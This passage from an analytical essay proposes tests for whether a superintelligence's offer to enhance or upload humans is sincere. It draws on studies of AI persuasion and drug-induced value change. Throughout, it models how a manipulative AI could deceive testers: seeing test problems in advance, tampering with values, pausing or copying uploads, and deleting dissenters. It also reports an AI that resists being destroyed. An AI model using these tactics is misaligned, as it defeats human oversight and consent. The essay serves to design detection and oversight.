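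Cutting the links is the direct test for borrowed ability, and a small-scale model of that test already exists. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let people use an AI assistant on 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. These people solved 57% of the last three, while a group that had never had the assistant solved 74%. The people who lost the assistant also skipped more problems. In a second experiment, with better-matched groups, the gap was smaller, at 71% to 77%.

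Volunteers might score below the comparison group just after losing the link because they had got out of the habit of persisting. Testers should therefore repeat the test after several weeks without the link before concluding that no improvement remains. They should not count scores from volunteers who are still linked. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles faster with AI than they later did alone.

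Many volunteers might refuse to be disconnected. METR's developers were only giving up a software tool for half their work, and one compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers refuse the test, and the 40 who take it solve 80% of the problems. If the 60 would have solved only 50%, the average for all 100 would be 62%. Volunteers should agree to the disconnection before their treatment, and testers should report refusals along with the scores.

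The arithmetic of the test is simple. Suppose 40 enhanced volunteers and 40 unenhanced people each attempt one problem from the same sealed set (all the figures here are illustrative). The volunteers solve 80% and the others 50%, a difference of 30 percentage points. Luck would produce some difference even if the uplift did nothing. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are:

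√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The observed difference is about three standard errors. If the uplift did nothing, luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 300 tests. This assumes the 40 results are independent, which is why each person attempts one problem. A single volunteer who solved 32 out of 40 problems would show much less about the other 9,999.

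Detecting a smaller gain requires testing more people. If the volunteers solved 60% of the problems and the others solved 50%, the difference would be less than one standard error with 40 people in each group. Each group would need about 440 people for the difference to reach three standard errors, which should be manageable with 10,000 volunteers.

### Looking for a blind spot

Volunteers with a blind spot would do very well on the tests described so far. To find it, testers could plant deceptions. For example, they could give volunteers the full text of a proposed law, along with a summary that omits a clause letting the law's sponsor overrule judges. Half the copies of the summary would name the keeper as the author, and the other half would name a human committee. If volunteers catch the omission less often when the keeper's name is on the summary, the name must be making the difference.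 Some summaries should be accurate, because otherwise a volunteer who objected to everything would look perceptive.

The blind spot might instead depend on the subject. A keeper could leave people alert to its mistakes about water pipes but not to bad arguments for giving it more control. Testers should put the same reasoning error into a plan for water pumps and a plan for who may shut the keeper down.

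Unenhanced people might also trust the keeper too much, so they should take this test as well. Suppose that, with every link cut, the volunteers find 80% of the deceptions labeled with a human name and 50% of those labeled with the keeper's, while the unenhanced group finds 50% and 45%. The volunteers' gap is 30 points and the unenhanced group's is 5, which leaves 25 points to explain. With 40 answers in each of the four categories, the standard error of that 25-point difference is about 15 points, so the result could still be due to chance. Testers would need about 130 answers in each category for a 25-point difference to equal three standard errors. A blind spot is harder to detect than a general lack of ability because testers have to measure a difference between two differences.

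The table shows the results that each kind of uplift might produce.

| Kind of uplift (illustrative) | Problems solved with the link | Problems solved without it | Deceptions found under a human name | Deceptions found under the keeper's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison group) | – | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| False insight | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Borrowed ability | 95% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
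| Blind spot | 95% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Real uplift | 95% | 80% | 80% | 75% |

The main weakness of this test is that people can plant only deceptions they can think of. Volunteers who caught every one might still miss subtler ones that a superintelligence could devise. The volunteers could write harder deceptions for each other, but none of them would think of deceptions that fell within any blind spot they all shared. It would help if some volunteers had become cleverer by methods that people developed without the keeper.

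An implant might also detect the test and turn off the blind spot until the test was over. Testers could make the test harder to detect by planting deceptions in the volunteers' everyday work over several months. They should also test again whenever the keeper updates an implant, since an update could create a new blind spot.

### What a test score misses

Someone can be very intelligent and able to do almost nothing with it. Recent attempts to define human power mathematically are useful here because they count the goals people can reach rather than the problems they can solve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure for AI systems to increase. The AI lists the goals a person might have, estimates the chance that the person would reach each one if they wanted to, and combines the chances:

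power = log₂ (sum, over all possible goals, of the chance of reaching each goal, squared)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the effective number of goals. Squaring the chances favours reliability. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching any of four has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The exponent needn't be exactly 2, but Heitzig and Potham regard that as a natural choice.

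Suppose a volunteer has 16 projects they might want to carry out, and before uplift has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. Their power is log₂ (16 × 0.5²), or 2 bits. After uplift, they would be certain to succeed at any of the 16, which raises their power to 4 bits. But if the keeper forbids 12 of the projects, their power is back to 2 bits, even though their success rate on the remaining four has doubled.

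A person's power can also grow without any change in their ability. In a simulation by Heitzig and Potham, a robot that tried to increase a human's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door blocking the human, and move out of the way. It did this in all five training runs without knowing where the human wanted to go.

Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an aim for AI systems. They don't use it to check enhancements, and it would need some changes for that purpose. The formula counts goals that people can reach only because the AI helps them, so by itself it doesn't discourage dependence. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might one day start acting at random or even trying to reduce human power. Testers could similarly calculate a volunteer's power under different assumptions about the keeper. A volunteer might be able to reach 16 goals with the keeper's help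 (4 bits), four without it (2 bits), and only one if the keeper tried to stop them (0 bits). Parity depends mostly on the volunteer's power when the keeper opposes them.

The measure also treats all goals alike. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) includes this among the explicit assumptions from which it derives a revised version of the formula. If one of the volunteer's 16 goals is to stop the keeper, losing the ability to do so reduces their power only from 4 bits to about 3.9. A manipulative keeper could raise the total by helping with hobbies and still remove the one power that threatened it. Testers would have to check which goals the volunteer could no longer achieve, as well as how many.

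Even a keeper that sincerely tried to maximise this measure might withhold something people need for parity. In the 2026 paper, an AI of this kind usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because a person who destroyed it would lose its help for good. Heitzig and Potham add that their measures almost certainly miss some subtle but important aspects of power. One may be influence over what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, points out that people can be disempowered while keeping all their abilities.

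### When the keeper can see the problems

The test fails if the keeper can read the problems in advance, because it could store the answers in the volunteers' implants, and cutting the links would then make no difference. Letting the keeper supply the problems would be just as bad, since it would know which ones fell inside a blind spot and could leave them out.

Even a modest risk that the test answers have leaked greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose volunteers with real uplift pass the test 90% of the time, and volunteers with hollow uplift pass 1% of the time without the answers and 90% of the time with them.

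| Chance that the keeper saw the problems (illustrative) | Chance that hollow uplift passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass, for real uplift against hollow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 90 |
| 10% | about 10% | about 9 |
| 50% | about 46% | about 2 |
| 100% | 90% | 1 |

Adding more problems barely helps. It can push the 1% towards zero, but the likelihood ratio cannot rise above 10 while there is a one in ten chance of a leak. Testers would gain much more by keeping the existing problems from leaking.

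That could be very difficult. The keeper may run the telephones, cameras and printers, and the volunteers' implants could record each problem and pass it on once the link was restored, so testers could use each problem only once. The keeper might also know the setters well enough to guess what they would write. The setters could write thousands of problems by hand and roll dice to choose among them, so that the keeper couldn't predict the choice. But if they had learned their subjects from the keeper's textbooks, it might still know roughly what all the problems would be.

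A keeper could also cheat without seeing the problems. If it controlled the comparison group's food or water, it could make its members slightly duller, and hollow uplift would then look real. Paper records of how well people did on similar problems before the keeper took charge would be a useful check. The keeper could also interfere with measures of power, because they need a model of what would happen if people pursued various goals. If the keeper provides that model, the resulting number of bits is not independent evidence.

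Under a dominant keeper, people may have nowhere to write test problems without it seeing them. The procedure is more promising while people still control a few buildings and can insist on independent testers before they accept the offer. A failed test would be informative even if the keeper had seen the problems. If the volunteers do no better than the comparison group, the uplift probably isn't working, and the keeper apparently hasn't given them the answers, though it could have. That result would fit a keeper that sincerely but wrongly believed in its implants better than one that was trying to deceive people.

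## Checking whether the enhancement has altered values

Volunteers who pass every test of ability might no longer care about what they cared about before the enhancement. In the tests for a blind spot, for example, they might find the clause that lets a law's sponsor overrule judges but see nothing wrong with it, so their excellent reasoning would pose no threat to a manipulative keeper.

The philosopher Alfred Mele says that a person values something, at least in a thin sense, if they feel motivated towards it and believe it is good. Someone else could therefore change a person's values by altering either the motivation or the belief. Drugs and implants seem more likely to alter the motivation, and persuasion the belief.

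### Accidents in an upgraded brain

An enhancement could change people's values without anyone intending it. In "Growing Up is Hard" (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the human brain is very difficult to upgrade because each part evolved to work with the other parts as they are now. A much larger frontal cortex has never evolved alongside the rest of a modern brain, so there is no reason to expect the combination to work. Even if one change does no harm, the next might, because the brain is already further from the conditions it evolved for. Yudkowsky notes that a slight chemical imbalance may be enough to make someone psychotic.

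Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which occurs when part of chromosome 7 is missing. People with the syndrome have trouble with most kinds of thinking, especially about shapes and numbers, but they often speak early and well. As children, they lack the usual fear of adult strangers. He takes his explanation from Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. In Deacon's account, the back of the brain is smaller than normal but the frontal lobes are not, so signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, have more influence than they should.

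If Deacon is right, enlarging the frontal lobes of a healthy brain might cause a similar imbalance. Someone who volunteered in order to plan better could lose their fear of strangers. But Deacon's explanation is a hypothesis about a condition that affects the brain from before birth, so it is only weak evidence of what implants might do to adults.

Yudkowsky warns that people who upgrade themselves might not notice their goals shifting gradually, and that some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear. A trial lasting a few months could miss both. He also mentions Bostrom's rule of thumb that if a mutation could easily have produced an enhancement, and the enhancement had no drawbacks, people would probably have it already. Anyone who offers a simple memory drug should therefore be able to say what its drawback is, or why evolution hasn't already produced the same effect.

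Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could upgrade people much more safely than they could upgrade themselves, because it could foresee the effects of each change and adjust the things that depended on it, directly or indirectly. This makes an accident a less convincing excuse. If a human team's implant makes volunteers unusually trusting, the team may well have made a mistake. A superintelligence that understands brains well enough to enhance them should have foreseen that change, or at least have noticed it and warned people.

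### Why a manipulator would want a little more trust

A manipulative superintelligence that could edit values would be unwise to make the volunteers worship it, because their families would notice. Making them trust it slightly more would be much harder to detect, since they would love the same people and keep the same politics, but ask it for a little less proof. This would also be more useful to it than almost any other change of the same size, because it would affect every decision in which the volunteers had to take its word for something.

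One of those decisions is whether to proceed to the next stage of uplift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that manipulation is commonly thought to invalidate consent. So if the first stage made volunteers more trusting, their agreement to the second would count for very little, even if they gave it gladly.

A small average shift can also decide a vote. Suppose half the volunteers support giving the keeper the last data centres under human guard, and their attitudes follow a bell curve. Moving everyone's attitude towards support by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) would raise support from 50% to about 58%, though few individuals would feel that they had changed.

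### What drugs and electrodes do to people's wants

Medicine provides good evidence that a treatment given for one purpose can change what people want. Doctors prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain's chemical messenger dopamine, to help people with Parkinson's disease move. Some of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues looked for these impulse-control disorders in 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that they chose the patients at random during clinic visits and that a manufacturer supported the study. The medical news site MDedge reported that 17% of the patients on agonists had at least one disorder, compared with 7% of the others. For compulsive buying alone, the figures were 7.2% and 2.9%. *Contributing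 Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with 15.4% of agonist users and 6.9% of non-users affected.

Doctors had decided who received which drug, so differences between the patients could explain part of these gaps. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence that the drugs are responsible. Disorders were more common in patients who had taken the drugs at higher doses or for longer, and they gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs. The sample was 411 people who had had Parkinson's for five years or less at the start, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*.

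About 46% of Corvol's patients developed a disorder within five years. Weintraub's figure was much lower, at 17%, partly because it counted only people who were affected at the time of the study. But estimates differ even for a single point in time. In a large study called ICARUS, between 26.5% and 29.3% of patients were affected at any one time, according to *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*.

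On Mele's definition, a patient who gambles compulsively but thinks gambling is a terrible idea has a new want but not a new value. A new want may soon lead to a new value, though, because someone who feels inexplicably at ease with a keeper could easily start to find reasons for the feeling.

The recovery of Corvol's patients suggests a test. Where it is safe, testers could stop a drug or switch off an implant for a few months and see whether the new attitude fades. Volunteers who came to trust the keeper because of a good argument should still remember the argument. If the trust fades and they can't say why, the treatment was probably producing it. But an attitude that outlasts the treatment could still have come from tampering. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people classified images with help from a biased AI and kept making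 its mistakes after the help ended.

Evidence about deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses into the brain, is more disputed. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* (Levy, Zurawel and colleagues, 2023) examined 48 Parkinson's patients at least a year after surgery. Most of their movement symptoms had improved. Families rated the patients as more apathetic and worse at organising themselves, although these results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. All the patients and caregivers said the mental and speech problems were tolerable given how much else had improved.

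Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) reached a more positive conclusion in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*. Before surgery, they asked patients to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and people close to them rated how strongly the patients showed each characteristic before surgery and six and twelve months later. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 reported a clear increase in at least one characteristic after six months and four reported a clear decrease. The people close to them gave very similar ratings.

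The study had no untreated comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the electrodes. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of research on the subject. Merner's question would also miss an increase in trust, which is the change a manipulative superintelligence would most like to make. Volunteers could become more trusting while keeping their humour, kindness and curiosity, so testers should ask them what they are afraid of gaining as well as losing.

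Relatives are useful witnesses but don't catch everything. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* found no systematic difference between patients' and caregivers' reports, though an earlier study had found one. Individual pairs often disagreed, with sometimes the patient and sometimes the caregiver reporting more symptoms. Five patients reported enough symptoms to pass the usual cut-off for some disorder, but their caregivers' answers passed it in only two of those cases.

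### What writing assistants and chatbots do to people's opinions

A thinking aid can alter people's opinions without touching their brains. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each version of the assistant shifted opinions towards its side by about a fifth of a standard deviation, the same size as the shift in the voting example.

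Most people did not notice the slant. Even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30% said that its suggestions were unbalanced. Their recollections of what they had thought before the task also shifted, by 14% of a standard deviation. Enhanced volunteers whose values had changed might therefore sincerely say that they had always felt this way.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, users' opinions moved nearly half a point on a five-point scale towards the position in the assistant's suggestions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. In the second, the researchers recorded people's opinions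 weeks beforehand and found that users moved away from their earlier views, while people who wrote alone did not. Both experiments measured only short-term effects.

Williams-Ceci's team warned some users about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Warnings do work in some settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT openly tried to change people's minds about economic policy and was less persuasive when they had heard that it was biased. The warnings may have helped because people knew ChatGPT was trying to persuade them, while users of a writing assistant think they are getting help, as volunteers with an implant would.

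Accepting only ideas they agree with may not protect people, because they can still be influenced by which ideas they are shown. The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could evaluate only the ones the assistant showed them. A keeper linked to someone's brain could influence them in the same way without ever suggesting anything they would reject.

Open persuasion has larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, for about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts and evidence,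 but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The advantage disappeared when AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human and faced debaters who had practised against it. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from delivering a lot of information in a short time. If so, an implant that let people absorb information faster might make them easier to persuade, although nobody has tested this.

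Persuasion can also affect opinions and actions differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to people about real petitions. In their second experiment, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. The comparison covers only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so a weak link between the two effects could still exist. Testers should still observe what volunteers do as well as ask what they think.

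The best evidence that hidden influence can fail comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the participant's own view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open conversation on the subject. The subject rarely came up, and 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot never saw it mentioned, but even those who did see an argument apparently moved very little.

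A keeper would have more opportunities to influence people than this chatbot had. People who live under it can hardly avoid discussing it, and an implant can change how someone feels without a conversation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every hidden attempt at influence succeeds.

People can also come to trust an AI without anyone tampering with them. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the four weeks before Velez and colleagues began the hidden persuasion, apparently just because people were using it. Flattery can also increase trust. The Transmitter describes a 2026 study of 11 models that agreed with users nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often called those models fair or objective.

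### Telling tampering from wisdom

Wiser people change their values too. Someone who learns how pigs live on factory farms may stop eating pork, and few adults want what they wanted at the age of ten. If volunteers became much more intelligent and their values stayed exactly the same, that would be slightly odd. Testers therefore need a way to distinguish a change that people reach by thinking from one that somebody else makes in them. (Whether someone with very different values is still the same person is a separate problem.)

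Philosophers have worked on this distinction mainly in debates about free will and autonomy. They often imagine what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, in which someone reprograms most of a person's beliefs and desires. Tampering with someone's values could be far more limited, but the same arguments apply.

Mele's best-known case is in his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who devotes herself to her work because of values she has developed over many years. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things and works less. Their dean wants more work from Beth and hires brainwashers, who study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight, without her knowledge. When Beth reflects on her new values, she wholeheartedly endorses them. Mele argues that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth is not, even though they now think alike.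 The brainwashers bypassed Beth's control over her own mind and left her with values she can't, in practice, get rid of.

The case shows that asking volunteers whether they stand by their new values is nearly useless, because Beth would pass any such interview that Ann would pass. Testers need evidence from before the change or about how it happened. They could ask a volunteer to retrace the steps that led to a new value, and Beth would have none. But a careful keeper could supply false ones, or spread the change over two years so that it felt like growth.

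Some philosophers deny that the history of a value matters in this way. McKenna counts Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf among them, and argues that their view is still viable. On that view, Beth might be as free and responsible as Ann. Testers don't have to resolve this dispute, because even if Beth is perfectly free, the dean had her brainwashed, and that should make her colleagues warier of the dean.

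John Christman's condition is easier to turn into a question for volunteers. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he argues that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to that process. They must also be able to reflect on the process properly, so accepting it only because of hypnosis or a drug does not count. Testers could tell volunteers how each new value came about and ask whether they accept that process.

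Testers should ask volunteers to judge the enhancement process before treatment, because someone who has been brainwashed might thank whoever did it. People can often judge a process fairly even if they can't appreciate its result. A ten-year-old who finds romance disgusting can accept that growing up and meeting people may change their mind. Similarly, a volunteer could agree in advance to trust the superintelligence more if they come to understand its plans, but not if an implant makes them calm whenever it speaks.

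Christman's condition also depends on an accurate description of the process, and the keeper may be the only one who can give it. People aren't good at describing the process themselves. Most of Williams-Ceci's participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, so they would have seen nothing to accept or resist.

Nesov suggests a standard that doesn't depend on one person's answers at one time. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* compares a person to a computer program. Whoever runs a program has to follow its instructions, or they would be running a different program. People are less predictable, since different events can lead the same person to very different decisions, so Nesov considers every life a person might have led, under every possible influence. This collection depends only on the person, not on what actually happens to them.

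Some of these possible lives have to be left out, such as those in which someone rewrites the person's brain. Acceptable lives include those with no superintelligence or brilliant swindler, and those with only mild and benign improvements in the person's thinking. The decisions the person reaches across the acceptable lives, taken together, are the ones that are legitimately theirs. A volunteer's trust in the keeper is probably sound if they would come to trust it in most of these lives, but probably not if they would do so only in lives that include the keeper's implant.

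Nesov devised this to argue that people can keep their agency in a world run by a superintelligence, not as a test for tampering. A serious problem with using it as a test is that only something like a superintelligence could work out all those lives. The keeper could do it and report whatever result it liked. Someone also has to decide which lives count as free of interference. Nesov would leave that mostly to the decisions the person makes within the lives, which is somewhat circular.

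One reader objected that people might lose their free will even if nobody tampered with their values directly, by deferring to the AI and never developing skills such as controlling their urges. Comparing their lives with lives without the AI might reveal this loss.

People can't examine many possible lives of one person, but they can compare similar people who receive different enhancements from different designers, or none. Those people's later values would be a small and imperfect sample of the kind Nesov has in mind.

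### Sealed statements and delayed treatment

No source sets out a full procedure for detecting value tampering, but these experiments and arguments can be combined into one. Before treatment, each volunteer writes a statement of what they care about. Merner's study is the nearest real model. A good statement would also include decisions about particular cases, such as whether the keeper should control the courts if crime would fall by half. Volunteers should say which changes in themselves they would welcome, which would alarm them, and what evidence would make them trust the keeper more.

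People's actions may not match their opinions, so testers should also record some real choices. They might give each volunteer money to divide between a group that audits the keeper and a charity the keeper runs, once before the treatment and again a year after it. A volunteer who still praises independent audits but no longer funds them may have changed in a way that a questionnaire would miss.

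The volunteers should seal these statements and leave paper copies with several people they trust. Sealing them prevents the keeper from learning which changes would give it away, or from altering the record. It also stops volunteers from rereading and repeating their old answers to seem consistent. Later, judges who don't know who was treated could compare the old and new answers. If the keeper can see into every house, the statements won't stay secret, but altering all the copies unnoticed would still be harder than altering one archive.

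Testers can then reuse the random split from the ability tests, treating 5,000 of the 10,000 volunteers first. The other 5,000 should preferably wait several years, because goals may drift slowly. Meanwhile, both groups should have the same amount of contact with the keeper, since ordinary use can raise trust by itself. Suppose trust rises by 12 points on a 100-point scale among treated volunteers and by 5 among those still waiting. The treatment then accounts for about 7 points, and the other 5 probably come from living under the keeper. If the treatment is the cause, the second group's trust should rise by a similar amount when that group is treated.

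The groups need to be large enough to reveal a small change, because a manipulative keeper would prefer one. With 5,000 people in each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.02 standard deviations. A shift of 0.034, the size that Velez and colleagues found, would be only 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Comparing each volunteer with their own sealed statement removes much of the variation between people. If that halved the standard error, the same shift would be 3.4 standard errors and very unlikely to be luck.

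### What a rise in trust would mean

A rise in trust caused by the treatment would still prove nothing by itself. Tampering would raise trust, but so would better judgement if the keeper was good, because cleverer people would see more clearly that it deserved their trust. If the rise is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and people should be as confident in the keeper as they were before.

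Testers could learn more by checking whether the volunteers' trust still depends on evidence. Children with Williams syndrome, for example, are friendly to strangers without having found them reliable. Testers could show treated and waiting volunteers the same proof that the keeper had broken a promise, then measure how far their trust fell. If the treated volunteers understood the proof but cared much less about it, they should have to explain why in terms that unenhanced people could check. They might have a good explanation, such as an emergency that made the promise impossible to keep.

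Enhancements from independent designers could help even more. Suppose a team of human scientists develops a memory drug without the keeper's help. The keeper has had no chance to build extra trust into it, so if volunteers who take it also come to trust the keeper more, tampering is a less likely explanation. The volunteers could still be mistaken, since they might be much cleverer than before and still unable to see through a superintelligence.

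The following illustrative table starts from a 20% chance that the keeper is benevolent and an 80% chance that it is manipulative. Among volunteers given the keeper's own enhancement, trust rises with probability 0.8 whether the keeper is benevolent or manipulative. Among those given an independent enhancement, the probability is 0.7 if the keeper is benevolent and 0.2 if it is manipulative.

| Result (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the keeper is benevolent |
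|---|---|---|
| Trust rises with the keeper's enhancement, and nobody tests another | 1 | 20% |
| Trust also rises with one independent enhancement | 3.5 | 47% |
| Trust also rises with two independent enhancements | about 12 | 75% |
| Trust rises with the keeper's enhancement but with neither independent one | about 0.14 | 3% |

The result in the last row is the most alarming because people who became cleverer without the keeper's help saw no new reason to trust it. A mistaken keeper might produce a similar pattern if its implants removed grief and anger. Its own volunteers might then approve of its plans for human happiness, while volunteers with other enhancements were horrified.

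The 75% figure depends heavily on the two designs being independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a manipulative keeper has secretly influenced both teams, perhaps through the software they use to model the brain, and that if it has, there is an 80% chance that trust rises in both groups. The likelihood ratio for two agreeing designs then falls from about 12 to 1.8, and the chance that the keeper is benevolent falls from 75% to 31%. A third or fourth design would add little if its designers used the same software. Some volunteers should also get their news and education from sources the keeper doesn't control. Otherwise, the keeper could persuade every group in the same way, whoever designed their enhancements.

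Designs can also share a fault by accident. Different companies developed ropinirole and pramipexole, two of the dopamine agonists that doctors most often linked to compulsive gambling, but both drugs act on the same system in the brain. Two independently designed memory drugs that worked in the same way might both make people more trusting. Testers should therefore prefer designs that use different mechanisms, such as a drug, a gene therapy and a training programme with no medical treatment.

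Independent designs are the safest from tampering, but if Yudkowsky is right, human teams are much more likely than a superintelligence to damage a brain by mistake. People could reduce that danger by accepting smaller improvements, but the volunteers would then be less able to judge the keeper, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that it deserved their trust.

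## Checking who controls an uploaded mind

Uploading is much harder to undo than taking a drug, which a volunteer can stop, or getting an implant, which a surgeon can switch off. The scan will most likely destroy the original brain, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, which likens the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. From then on, the volunteer exists only as software and depends on whoever runs the computer, here called the host.

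Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that a sufficiently accurate copy of a person would be conscious and that the person would survive as the copy. This section assumes they are right, because if the volunteer died in the scanner, that would be a more serious problem than who owns the computer.

### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody has uploaded even a fly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating one. An emulation reproduces the processes inside the brain that cause its behaviour, while a simulation only has to produce the same behaviour. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would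 probably invent one.

To emulate a brain, researchers must record its activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death, and build a working model from both. They have complete wiring maps only for very small animals, such as roundworms and fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The Allen Institute, which studies the brain, expects human emulation in a few decades, though a superintelligence could presumably manage it sooner.

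Two episodes in 2026 led some people to believe that the first upload was a fly. In March, Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned its antennae, and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the model brain supplied only a few signals, such as when to turn, and that separately trained software moved the legs. The model largely lacked learning, hormones and states such as hunger. In September, programmers connected video games to a map of a male fly's nervous system that Google and its partners had released. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". The map shows how many connections two neurons have, but not how strong or fast those connections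 are.

These flies also show that outward behaviour proves little. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that software already able to generate walking and grooming could turn even random signals into fly-like behaviour. People could mistake an imitation of a person for an upload in the same way. Suppose a volunteer called Ana is scanned, and a week later her family sees her on a screen, making her usual jokes and praising the keeper. A superintelligence could produce all of this from her letters and videos without emulating her.

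The foundation proposes comparing activity inside the emulation with activity in the living brain. Ana's family would need recordings of her brain from before the scan, stored where the keeper couldn't alter them, and a way to look inside the running machine. Even then they could compare only a small sample, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

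### What a host can do to an upload

Sandberg (2014) warns in *Ethics of brain emulations* that anyone with access to the computer running an emulated person could erase or change that person, or copy them without their knowledge. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) compares this to having an undetectable implant that lets someone else change your personality or kill you by pressing a button. Each of these powers interferes with the checks described in the last two sections.

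An upload can't feel a pause, because nothing happens in its mind until the host starts it again. If Ana asks an awkward question, the host can stop her, spend a year preparing its answer, and then give a reply that seems instant to her. She would find it just as hard to notice being slowed down if the host also supplied her clock. At a tenth of normal speed, a 30-day period for objecting to one of the keeper's plans would give her three days to think. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time.

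The host can also read Ana's thoughts. The tests for a blind spot worked only if the keeper didn't know which documents contained a planted deception, but if Ana designs such a test herself, the host can know about it as soon as she thinks of it.

Copying is probably more useful to a manipulator. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack, then use that attack on every other copy. Suppose the host tries 1,000 different speeches on 1,000 copies of Ana, and each speech has a one in 200 chance of persuading her. At least one will almost certainly succeed. The host then gives that speech to Ana under the same conditions, and she experiences it as a very good argument.

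If Ana, an uploaded mind, refuses something, the host can restore the version of her from before she refused and ask again. Suppose small differences in a conversation affect her answer, and she would agree to give up a human veto only one time in ten. The host would need ten attempts on average, and 44 attempts would give it a 99% chance of success. Ana would remember only the conversation in which she agreed.

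The keeper can distort a survey of the uploads by deleting those who distrust it. Suppose it uploads 10,000 people and 3,000 of them come to distrust it. If it deletes 2,900 of those, impersonates them to their families, and leaves their names out of the survey, then 7,000 of the remaining 7,100 uploads, or about 99%, will truthfully report that they trust it.

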